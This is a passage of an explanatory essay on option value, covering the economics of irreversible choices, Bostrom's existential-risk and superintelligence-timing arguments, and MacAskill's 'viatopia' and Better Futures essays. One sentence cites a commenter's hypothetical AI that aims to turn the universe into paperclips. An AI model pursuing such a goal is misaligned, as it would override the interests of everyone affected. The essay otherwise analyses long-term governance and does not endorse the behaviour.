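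The usual method replaces each uncertain benefit with its average. Suppose a forest is equally likely to be worth €100 million or nothing, and a road through it would be worth €60 million. The forest counts as €50 million, so the planner builds the road. But if she will know the forest's value in five years, she can wait. She will then keep the forest if it is worth €100 million and build the road if it is worth nothing, which gives her €80 million on average, minus the cost of five years without the road. The extra €20 million is the option value of leaving the forest alone. (Economists often call it "quasi-option value", because they also use "option value" to mean something else.) The planner doesn't have to dislike risk to want it, since she is only comparing averages.

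The same reasoning counts against promising to keep the forest forever. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, a planner who waits also keeps the forest for now, so she loses nothing compared with one who has promised never to fell it. She can still build the road if the forest turns out to be worth little.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the size of the effect in a partly hypothetical case. A wild perennial relative of maize grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop. The economists assumed a one in four chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit. On average, the future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, so developing at once made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those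 of preservation by at least that much. The $3.1 billion did not justify developing at once, because a planner who waited could still develop the land later and receive those benefits.

Estimates of option value from real cases vary a lot. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over three quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up.

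### A season offshore

Suppose the families choosing rules for their island know that one plan is better, but not which. Common land and private plots are equally likely to be right. The right plan is worth 100 points and the wrong one 20, and the families cannot change plans after they land. Choosing now is worth 60 points on average.

They could instead stay on the ship for a season and study the island, but they would lose 10 points by waiting. The study has a probability q of revealing the right plan. If it fails, they have to guess. Waiting is worth 100q + 60(1 − q) − 10, or 50 + 40q, which is more than the 60 points for guessing now if q is above 0.25.

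The option value here is 40q, which is never negative but can be less than what the families lose by waiting. If q is 0.1, for example, they would give up 10 points for an option worth 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist for confusing the option value of preservation with its net benefit. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

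Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice is hard to reverse. If the families could switch plans without losing any points and continue their study ashore, they should land at once, try either plan, and switch if the study shows they were wrong. Doing this is worth 60 + 40q, which is 10 points more than waiting for any value of q. Landing now can be better than waiting even if switching would lose them many points. If q is 0.8, they should land now as long as they would lose fewer than 25 points by switching.

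They must also expect to learn something and be able to act on it. If q is zero, they lose 10 points by waiting and still have to guess. If q is 0.8, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that the families would follow the study's advice instead of quarrelling and tossing a coin, the study has only a 24 per cent chance of helping them. Waiting is then worth 59.6 points, so they should choose now.

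While the families wait, another ship may also land first and impose rules that make the island worth nothing to them. If r is the chance that this happens, waiting is worth (1 − r)(60 + 40q) − 10.

| Chance that study reveals the right plan (q) | Worth of waiting if r = 0 | If r = 10% | If r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 44 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 53 | 42.5 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 62 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 72.8 | 59 |
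| 1 | 90 | 80 | 65 |

With q at 0.8, waiting is worthwhile only if r is below about 24 per cent. If r is above 30 per cent, even a study that is certain to succeed isn't worth waiting for.

If the families can wait for several seasons, they have to decide when to stop. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argued that businesses in a similar position should invest only when deferring a project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Suppose another ship is no danger, each season of waiting loses the families 10 points, and their chance of finding the answer is 50 per cent in the first season, 30 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. The second season is worth 12 points to families who are still unsure, but the third is worth only 4. They should wait for two seasons at most and then land, even if they still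 don't know.

### Learning by landing

The families can study the soil from a boat, but they may not find out how common land affects friendships until they have farmed it together. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information people can get without developing land from information they can get only by developing it. For example, botanists can test a wild plant for medicinal uses while its habitat stays intact, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If people can learn only by acting, the prospect of learning gives them a reason to do at least some of what they were thinking of putting off.

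We can learn much of what we want to know about societies only by trying them out. People had to found a kibbutz, for example, to discover how it would raise children. The post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* suggests piloting a smaller or more reversible version of a risky action. In a community of a hundred families, ten could farm in common for five years while the others keep private plots, much as Popper and Nozick would have advised.

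A pilot's value depends on how much a small trial reveals. One well may be enough to show that there is oil. But ten families who volunteered to share land and know each other well may reveal very little about how a hundred would manage, especially if some of the hundred are lazy. The families would then have to choose between a larger trial, which is harder to undo, and a decision based on weak evidence.

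### Bostrom's genie

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom applies option value to humanity as a whole. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any future it wishes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was in fact dismally flawed. The genie removes every practical obstacle, so the only remaining danger is that people are wrong about what is good.

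Bostrom thinks we may well be wrong about that, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes yet. He concludes that we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. To learn what to aim for, our successors would need much more knowledge and better judgement than we have. They would also need more technology and resources, and a greater ability to solve global problems together, in order to achieve it. And their values must not have become corrupted.

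The main threat to all this is what Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe, either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A terrible regime that nobody could ever remove would count, even if everyone survived. As a rule of thumb, he recommends maximising the chance of avoiding any such catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects that people can also change the long-term future substantially in other ways, so a policy aimed only at avoiding catastrophes may miss some of the best opportunities.

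Keeping options open in Bostrom's sense can require humanity to move faster. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could have stayed on the launch pad for years and could drift through space for much longer, but can't stay where it is. Hovering to save fuel would only delay a crash, so the crew's best chance is to burn fuel faster until they escape the Earth's gravity. The order of events also matters. If someone discovers a cheap weapon of mass destruction before governments can control who makes it, technological progress will have reduced humanity's options.

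The argument for keeping options open is persuasive for questions we don't know the answer to, such as whether people should live for a thousand years. It is much less persuasive for questions we have already answered. For example, nobody should want to keep slavery available in case later generations find merit in it.

### Who will hold the options?

The power to improve a constitution is usually also the power to ruin it. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* calls this "option disvalue". The people who wrote West Germany's 1949 constitution had seen a democracy abolish itself, so they prohibited any amendment that would end democracy or the protection of human dignity. Few Germans regret losing the option to make those changes.

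The post argues against the view that humanity should survive for now because later generations can always end civilisation if the future looks bad. The people in the worst futures would be the least likely to make that decision, because if they could reflect carefully and act together for everyone's good, their world would probably not be so terrible. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious rulers, who would choose worse than we would. Lukas Gloor, also quoted there, objects that leaving the decision to our descendants ensures a good choice only when it matters least, because thoughtful and unselfish people are already in charge.

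Suppose a new settlement has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 100 points and a 30 per cent chance of being worth minus 200. On average it is worth 10 points. If its people could always disband a bad settlement and end up at zero, the average would rise to 70, so the right to disband seems to be worth 60 points. But a settlement may go wrong because a tyrant takes over, who could stop people from disbanding it. If people could use the right in only one bad settlement in ten, the average would be 16, and the right would be worth only 6 points.

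The post recommends spending some effort now on preventing the worst futures, because the people living in them may be unable to. It does not recommend letting humanity die out. Gloor also accepts that option value has some weight, since our descendants will know more than we do and could discover considerations that change our priorities. Another commenter points out that the objection applies only to using option value as a reason to prevent extinction, not to option value in general.

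Bostrom could answer that he proposed trusting only successors whose values are uncorrupted. This is fair, but it makes his advice harder to follow. The medieval visitor who is appalled by lending at interest would think our values have become corrupted, while we think they have improved. We need some view of which values are good before we can decide which changes count as corruption.

Even honest reflection may lead to outcomes we would not like. A commenter on the post finds option value most convincing when the options are one's own, because humanity as a whole may choose things he considers horrifying, such as severe punishment of outsiders. He imagines machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips and first take time to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, a delay that would not reassure anybody.

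### People who can't wait

A delay can harm people who will never benefit from what others learn. The families lose 10 points on average from a season on the ship, but an elderly passenger may die before the season ends.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching AI far more capable than people to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could develop medicine that would save most of them. Suppose it kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's, raising people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then give people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

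That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. A third choice, besides launching now or never, is to delay while researchers try to make the AI safer. In Bostrom's model the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast progress soon makes the launch fairly safe and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait. If people care less about years that are further away, they should generally wait longer, unless life after the launch would be so much better that they are impatient for it to begin.

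Bostrom deliberately limits these calculations to people who are alive now. He notes that when his earlier work also counted everyone who might live later, very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of catastrophe. Many people alive now also want the world to outlast them, and a count of their own life-years leaves that out. So the paper doesn't show that a short wait is best overall, but it does show that anyone who recommends a long one has to explain why future people's interests should outweigh the lives of those who will die in the meantime.

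### Orchards and posters

Some good things depend on people giving up alternatives. A family has little reason to plant an orchard that takes ten years to bear fruit if the village can reassign its plot next spring. A marriage in which both partners are always looking for someone better differs from one in which they have stopped looking, and many people would say it is worse.

Commitment can also change the people who make it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for choices that are likely to alter a person's beliefs and values. Someone wondering whether to enter a convent can collect information for years without learning how she would see the world as a nun. Waiting doesn't help her much with that question, and if she enters, she will judge the decision by values she may not hold now.

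There is also some evidence that people are happier with choices they can't undo. Positively Positive, a popular website, describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in which people chose an art poster to keep. Those who could exchange it within thirty days were less happy with it than those who couldn't. But choosing a poster is very different from choosing a constitution, and it is unclear whether the people who couldn't exchange their posters had come to appreciate them or had merely talked themselves into liking them.

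The theory is consistent with all of this, because it can count a lost orchard as part of what people give up to keep options open. But they may give up much more than it seems, because the loss includes everything they would have built if they had felt secure. People can often commit to one thing while keeping other options open. For example, the village can grant thirty-year leases, which are long enough for an orchard and still let the grandchildren divide the land differently. An option is also worth nothing to people who never use it. If the families always find a reason to stay on the ship for one more season, they will keep losing 10 points and never gain the 100.

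### Choosing which options to keep

Nobody can keep every option open. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, a government that cuts emissions spends money it can't get back, while one that waits for better science allows warming it can't reverse. Each course keeps one option open by closing another, so the government can't choose between them just by trying to keep its options open.

Counting options doesn't help either. A country with forty brands of toothpaste and one political party has not kept more open than a country with two of each. We need to know which options matter, and that depends on what is valuable, which is what we were hoping to learn more about. If the families leave the island empty, people can still found any kind of society there later, but the families will never live the lives they would have had there.

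Sometimes people have to give up one option to protect the rest. If anyone could make Bostrom's cheap weapon, someone would eventually use it, and then nobody would have many choices left. Preventing that would require inspections, so people would have to give up the option of being left alone.

People don't have to agree on an ideal to agree that some options are worth keeping. The families will need fertile soil and clean water whether they choose common land or private plots. They will also want an honest record of the harvests and some way to replace their leaders. They can protect all of these before they know which plan is right. But they may disagree from the start about whether to preserve other things. If some families want to fell the island's only forest for timber and others think it is sacred, leaving it alone while they decide gives the second group what it wants for as long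 as the discussion lasts.

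## Can we aim for a good starting point without choosing a destination?

The families offshore can protect the soil and the water before they know how they want to live. William MacAskill thinks humanity could do something similar. In his January 2026 essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he recommends aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A near-best future achieves most of the value of the best future people could feasibly reach. MacAskill compares humanity to lost travellers who should climb to higher ground before they decide where to go.

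He is writing about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He expects it to change society too fast for people to deal with problems as they come up, and sees little reason to think that markets and rivalry between states would lead to anything close to the best result. But the idea of a viatopia doesn't depend on AI. A newly independent country is in a similar position, because the laws it passes in its first few years may last for centuries.

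### Neither a blueprint nor a list of repairs

MacAskill rejects utopianism, which he defines as working out an ideal end-state and aiming for it, because each generation's ideal has looked wrong to later ones. His own approach reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since later generations may also find fault with our idea of a good starting point. When John Locke argued for religious toleration in 1689, he excluded atheists because he thought nobody could trust their promises. He was describing conditions for living together, not an ideal society, and most of his admirers now think he was wrong to exclude atheists.

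MacAskill has more sympathy for protopianism, Kevin Kelly's term for steady small improvements, which he treats as much the same as Popper's piecemeal engineering. But he objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to decide which to tackle first. They might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to improve security and cooperation.

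This is a little unfair to Popper, whose reformers do set priorities by starting with the most urgent evils. But reformers who go by urgency will favour harms that people can already see. They will put a disease that kills a million people this year ahead of a decision that won't matter until 2090, even if nobody can ever reverse that decision.

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, MacAskill suggested one such decision, a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Whoever arrives first might gain a lasting advantage, and he thinks humanity isn't yet ready to decide how to govern space or share it out. The ban would not relieve disease or hunger today, so a protopian who deals only with the most urgent current problems would have no reason to propose it.

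### Half as good as a guarantee

A footnote in the essay defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of everything that might happen, weighted by the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. An outcome is the whole history of a society, not just its final state. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

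Suppose this observer lists 10,000 equally likely histories and ranks them from worst to best. The best feasible outcome is roughly the second from the top. If that outcome is worth 1,000 points, and a history with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0, a society needs an expected value of at least 500 to be a viatopia.

| Society | What it leads to | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
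| A | A 50% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 500 | Yes |
| B | 500 for certain | 500 | Yes |
| C | A 60% chance of 1,000, otherwise −300 | 480 | No |
| D | A 1% chance of 50,000, otherwise 0 | 500 | Yes |

Society A fits MacAskill's informal description fairly well. Society B doesn't, because it has no chance of a near-best future, but it still meets the exact definition. Society C will probably achieve the best feasible outcome, but it doesn't qualify because of the harm it risks. Excluding it seems reasonable.

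Society D will almost certainly achieve nothing of value. It still qualifies because a few histories could be far better than the best feasible outcome, as long as their combined chance, judged from today, is less than 1 in 10,000. MacAskill could exclude D by capping the value of any history at 1,000 points, which would make D worth only 10.

The standard also depends on how likely good futures are. If only one history in a million is wonderful and the rest are worth 10 points or less, the best feasible outcome is worth at most 10. A society would then need an expected value of only 5 to be a viatopia.

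### Does a viatopia need a ranking?

People can aim for a viatopia without choosing a destination, but the definition still assumes that possible destinations can be ranked. The observer can't find the 99.99th percentile without ranking histories. Saying that one society is worth half as much as another also requires measuring their value on a scale with a meaningful zero. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, so 10°C is not half as hot as 20°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 50 and 68 degrees.

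This assumption is still much weaker than a utopian's. It doesn't require anyone to know the ranking, describe the best future or get others to agree on it. There doesn't even have to be a single best future, since many very different ones could tie for best.

A follower of Isaiah Berlin would still object that there is no correct rate at which to trade some values for others. Suppose security may reasonably count for anything between 40 and 60 per cent of an outcome's value, with independence making up the rest, and the best feasible outcome scores 1,000 on both. Suppose also that a society is certain to reach a future that scores 700 for security and 200 for independence. The society is worth 500 if security counts for 60 per cent, which makes it a viatopia, but only 400 if security counts for 40 per cent, which is too low.

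MacAskill wants people with many different moral views to be able to use the concept of viatopia. Defining an outcome as a whole history works well for this, because someone who thinks a future can't be good if a dictator imposed it can give such histories a low value, however happy people are in them. For people who don't think value comes in amounts, he would define a viatopia as a state with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. For those who reject impartial value altogether, he would compare states by their "expected choiceworthiness", which is roughly how much reason there is to choose each.

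The change for people who reject amounts of value doesn't solve their problem. Without amounts, "near-best" can only mean near the top of the ranking, and if only one future is good, the second-best could be dreadful. "Astronomically bad" has the same problem. Expected choiceworthiness is an average, so it also requires amounts, and on some views those amounts differ from person to person. A nun and a trader might then have reason to choose different waystations.

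A better solution would be to adapt Sen's rule for choosing when no option is best, and call a future near-best if no feasible future is much better. Common land and private plots could then both be near-best even if neither is better than the other. People would still have to judge when one future is much better than another, but Berlin was willing to make some such judgements.

The definition also doesn't specify what the observer knows about ethics. If she knows which futures are best, nobody else can tell whether a society is a viatopia. If she is as unsure as we are, she has to average a society's value across moral theories. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident in hedonism, under which Karnofsky's world of constant pleasure is worth 1,000 points, and 50 per cent confident in a theory under which it is worth 0. A society certain to become that world would be worth 500 points and count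 as a viatopia, although it would already have chosen its destination.

### Goods for any journey

To work out what a viatopia would need, MacAskill adapts an idea from Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. They include health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and wealth. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. He offers a provisional list:

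- Plenty of material wealth
- Advanced science and technology
- Enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that cost more than anyone wins
- Trade that benefits everyone who takes part
- Very little risk of catastrophe

A society could have all of these and still use them badly, so he adds some conditions that would help it steer:

- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
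- Better arguments and ideas win collective debates over time.
- Ways of making decisions help people achieve what they value as fully as possible.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

Few people would object to most of these goods, but societies sometimes have to trade one for another. Suppose a new technology would double a society's wealth but has a 5 per cent chance of destroying it, and that everyone values the society at 100 points today. People who want to build a huge civilisation might think that doubling its wealth doubles its value, so for them using the technology raises the expected value to 190. People who would be content with quiet villages might think the extra wealth adds only 1 point, so for them the expected value falls to about 96. Both groups want wealth and safety, but they need some idea of their destination to decide how much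 safety to give up for wealth.

The goods also aren't equally useful for every way of life. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty can give his money away, but it is harder for him to refuse something that belongs to a whole society. An Amish family that chooses not to own a computer still has to live in a world that computers have transformed. People who believe that God has already revealed the truth may also see encouragement to reflect on their values as an attempt to make them lose their faith.

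A viatopia can therefore be neutral between many visions of the future, but not all. MacAskill doesn't claim complete neutrality for it. In a footnote, he associates liberal neutrality, the ideal that the state should take no view on what is morally good, with protopianism rather than with his own approach.

### Ten thousand years of debate

MacAskill names several possible forms of viatopia, including Nozick's meta-utopia and Scott Alexander's Archipelago. He and the philosopher Toby Ord have also promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the best society would be. People would put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until they better understood what is valuable. Torges recalls in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) that in 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years,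 and in another interview suggested it might take a million years.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson attacks the idea of a long reflection. He warns, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that people would get used to a static world of discussion and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if a hundred groups all had to agree and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of ending it would be 0.6 per cent. A majority vote would make it much easier to end, but 51 groups could then make an irreversible choice for the other 49.

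Hanson also doubts that anyone could prevent irreversible change for many centuries. The reference article *Long reflection* describes a related criticism. To become safe from catastrophe, people would almost certainly have to make large, irreversible decisions about world government, space and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions that the long reflection is supposed to inform.

This objection is serious because an authority strong enough to stop everyone from making a deadly virus could probably also control who takes part in the debate. People could still postpone some decisions, since preventing a virus doesn't require them to decide who will own other planets. But they will have to make some big choices before they know what is good.

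Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could keep the debate going for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment. He also suggests that moral philosophy may need to take place in real situations. If so, people in a long reflection would have the same problem as the families offshore, who can't learn how common land affects friendships until they farm it together. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. That could happen if people who only debate miss mistakes they would discover by building things, as an engineer does when her bridge falls down.

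### Could AI do the reflecting?

MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking, so he doesn't require a viatopia to last. Torges has the impression that some people in the field take seriously the idea that reflection could be finished in weeks or months. He objects that it includes two processes. The first is learning, or forming more accurate beliefs, which AI could speed up enormously. The second, which he calls becoming, is changing what one values and how one makes decisions.

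Suppose an AI simulates a man who wants revenge and tells him that he would stop wanting it if he grew wiser. He believes the AI but still wants revenge. Torges thinks the man would have to change through his own experience, which takes time on the scale of a human life. Simulations of different kinds of reflection might also give different answers, and he would have to choose which to trust. He couldn't avoid choosing by letting an AI decide for him, because he would still have to choose whether it should act on his present values or on the values he might come to have.

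If there are moral facts, an AI might discover them quickly. Torges replies that people would still have to care about these facts, and might find them alien or abhorrent at first.

The line between learning something and changing as a person isn't always clear. Someone who reads about how a farm keeps its hens may stop eating eggs that evening, perhaps because she already cared about cruelty and only lacked the facts. Learning to forgive an enemy usually takes longer. If many important changes are like forgiveness, a few months of reflection will mostly give people conclusions they have to take on trust. Reflection that lasts for generations is open to Hanson's objections.

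### Who is "we"?

A commenter on the essay in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, objected to his use of "we". The commenter argued that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it, so hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian.

A viatopia requires less agreement than a utopia, since people can agree on a waystation without agreeing on a destination. But if they can't agree on the waystation, someone has to impose it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* suggests that abundance would help, because most people are "satisficers" who are content once they have met their main needs and desires. Abundance may be a good way to prevent revolts, but people can be content without having any say in what happens next, as most citizens of *Brave New World* are. It also wouldn't satisfy Nozick's imperialistic utopians, who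 want everyone else to live by their rules.

MacAskill wants to spread power widely. In highlights from his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting. He adds that people who gain total power have often been cruel, and that they are less likely to reflect well when they don't have to deal with others as equals.

For the same reason, MacAskill would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than the United States alone, since any one democracy might become authoritarian. If each of five countries had an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is about 0.03 per cent. In practice the risks are correlated. Several European democracies collapsed in the 1930s, partly because of the same economic crisis. A coalition of five would also leave out most of humanity.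 MacAskill admits there is a "huge tension" between such a project and his fear of concentrated power, and he isn't sure the project would be better than leaving development to regulated private companies.

Charbel Raphael proposes combining three approaches. Small communities would try out positive visions, a budget would pay for solving the most urgent problems one by one, and viatopia would provide a shared culture. The shared culture would be the hardest part, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. Raphael cites the United Nations Charter as an example of people agreeing on common principles without becoming uniform. But the Charter also gave five countries a permanent veto, which they can use to block amendments to it.

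### Should the open state ever end?

MacAskill tries to distinguish protecting an open process from locking in an outcome. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he uses the term "lock-out" for deliberately locking in a process that keeps later choices open, and gives an idealised version of the United States Constitution as an example. Wiblin points out that if lock-in is easy, the process is easier to protect but outcomes are harder to keep open, and MacAskill agrees that this is a tension.

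The US Constitution shows how a process can favour some outcomes. Americans have used it to change a great deal, but until 1808 it barred any amendment that would ban the import of slaves. It also bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, which still guarantees Wyoming as many senators as California.

Another reader of the essay asked whether society should aim for a viatopia "all the way down", never treating any answer about how to live as final. The reader feared people might leave a viatopia for a future that looked excellent to them but was narrow and pitiable.

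MacAskill's definition allows a viatopia to last forever. Since an outcome is a whole history, a society that never stops revising its rules can have a near-best history if people live well throughout. They don't have to postpone everything until the debate is over. For example, the families could farm common land for three centuries and still keep the right to divide it.

But people can't keep every decision open. Once settlers have left for another star, nobody may be able to call them back. Waiting forever is also a choice about the future, because humanity would never settle other stars. MacAskill's proposal to wait until 2100 would at least set a date for reconsidering. If the ban expired automatically, a small group couldn't extend it with a veto, which would avoid one of the problems Hanson raises. However, if people still hadn't agreed how to share out space by then, the first settlers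 to leave might decide for everyone else.

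## How much could be lost by not pursuing the best vision?

MacAskill wants humanity to start from a viatopia partly because he thinks most futures that people would happily accept are worth only a small fraction of the best ones. If he is right, a society that picks the best of a few decent designs could lose nearly all the value it could have achieved without its citizens ever noticing.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, considers a case in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, a future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 10 points out of 100, or 2 points on average. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add an 80 per cent chance of 90 more points, or 72 on average, which is 36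 times as much. These numbers are close to MacAskill's own estimates, but they measure only the size of the possible gains, and he is much less sure that anyone can do much to achieve them.

### A wonderful future with a mistake in it

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes the most detailed case for pursuing the best vision. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, and hardly any animals suffer.

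MacAskill and finm (2025) assess how good a common-sense utopia would be by comparing it with gambles. If it is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible future, having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of that future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, they admit that intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia over such a gamble. They think intuition is mistaken, because even this society could be getting something very important wrong.

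A society's population might be the wrong size. If a society's value is the total wellbeing in it, a society of a hundred billion people would achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible, because far more people could live happily across many galaxies. But if wellbeing counts in a society's favour only above a certain level, and counts against it below that level, a vast population of mildly contented people could be worse than no population at all.

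The same is true of digital minds, meaning computer programs whose interests matter morally. If people own them as they now own software, an enormous number of minds might have much worse lives than they could. If digital minds get the vote, they could multiply until they outvote everybody else, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

People in the common-sense utopia might be content with either mistake. Women and enslaved people could protest against their treatment, but people who were never born can't protest, and designers could make digital servants that never want to. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that most past societies contained serious wrongs that many of their members didn't recognise. They think today's treatment of farmed animals may be another such wrong.

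This is good evidence that a society can be badly wrong without knowing it, but weaker evidence that any particular future would lose most of its value, because each supposed mistake counts as one only under some moral theories.

### Five factors at 60 per cent

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw can do so much damage because a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world of happy, free clones might be worth little because it lacks diversity. The table compares multiplying five factors with averaging them.

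| Scores on the five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on each | 90% | 59% |
| 60% on each | 60% | 8% |
| 100% on four, 10% on one | 82% | 10% |
| 100% on four, 0% on one | 80% | 0% |

In their model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Futures score about 0.03 on average, while one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Only about one in 65 scores above 0.24, half that level.

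Multiplying the factors is appropriate if each is worthless without the others. Otherwise it exaggerates the harm. Chronic pain may make a woman's life much worse, but it doesn't take away almost all the value of her friendships.

The result also depends on how many factors there are. If we split "happiness" into "pleasure" and "absence of suffering" and score each at 60 per cent, there are six factors instead of five, and the product drops from 8 per cent to 5, although nothing about the future has changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have less than a billionth of a billionth of the value of a near-best one.

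The same post objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A future with both tormented animals and tormented digital minds could then be rated excellent.

It is also doubtful that the model's five factors are independent, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about population. If the factors always had the same value as each other, the average future would score about 0.17 instead of 0.03, even though no factor had improved on average. So improving how a society makes decisions in general may be more useful than resolving one moral question at a time.

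In a comment on the summary, Carl Shulman argued that extreme fragility makes it less worthwhile to work on the quality of the future. If the future's value is the product of a hundred factors, each at 60 per cent, perfecting one still leaves the future almost worthless. MacAskill replied that this may not apply to five factors, where perfecting one would raise the product from 8 per cent to 13, and perfecting two would raise it to 22. The case for optimising is therefore strongest when value is moderately fragile.

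### When is a great future easy to reach?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make an argument that doesn't depend on multiplying. They call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "fussy" if very few would. Whether a view is easygoing or fussy depends largely on how value grows as people use more resources.

| How value adds up | What a future needs to be at least half as good as the best |
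|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Nearly all reachable galaxies, put to nearly the best use |
| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity can affect so little of the universe that it never gets near the limit |
| Up to a low limit on what humanity adds, with good and bad things counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Up to a low limit on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad things from good | A moderate surplus of good things |

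There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so on the first view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. On the third view, a civilisation could fill all of these galaxies and still fall short because it used one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources, about one star system's worth, for something bad.

Only the last view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of bad things, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

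That is an odd result, but the first view has odd results too. It ranks a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who reject that gamble have a reason to doubt the first view, just as the case of the two million galaxies is a reason to doubt the easygoing one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views on which some futures can't be ranked against each other, so their survey doesn't cover Berlin's view that there is no correct rate of exchange between liberty and equality.

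Someone unsure which view is right might average the values the views assign to a future. In one example, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones, which averages 0.53. But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Other methods give that view more influence, and none is generally accepted.

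Even on a fussy view, a future that misses most of the possible value need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers, Moorhouse stressed that all the joy and freedom in a common-sense utopia would be real. Such a utopia could be far better than today's world and still be worth very little compared with the best possible future.

### A narrow target is easy to miss

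If very few futures are near the best, anyone who picks one vision today will probably pick the wrong one. Suppose a movement must answer five moral questions to design its society, and has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting each right. Its chance of getting all five right is about 8 per cent. If a single wrong answer loses most of the value, the movement has about a 92 per cent chance of losing most of it, however well it carries out its plan.

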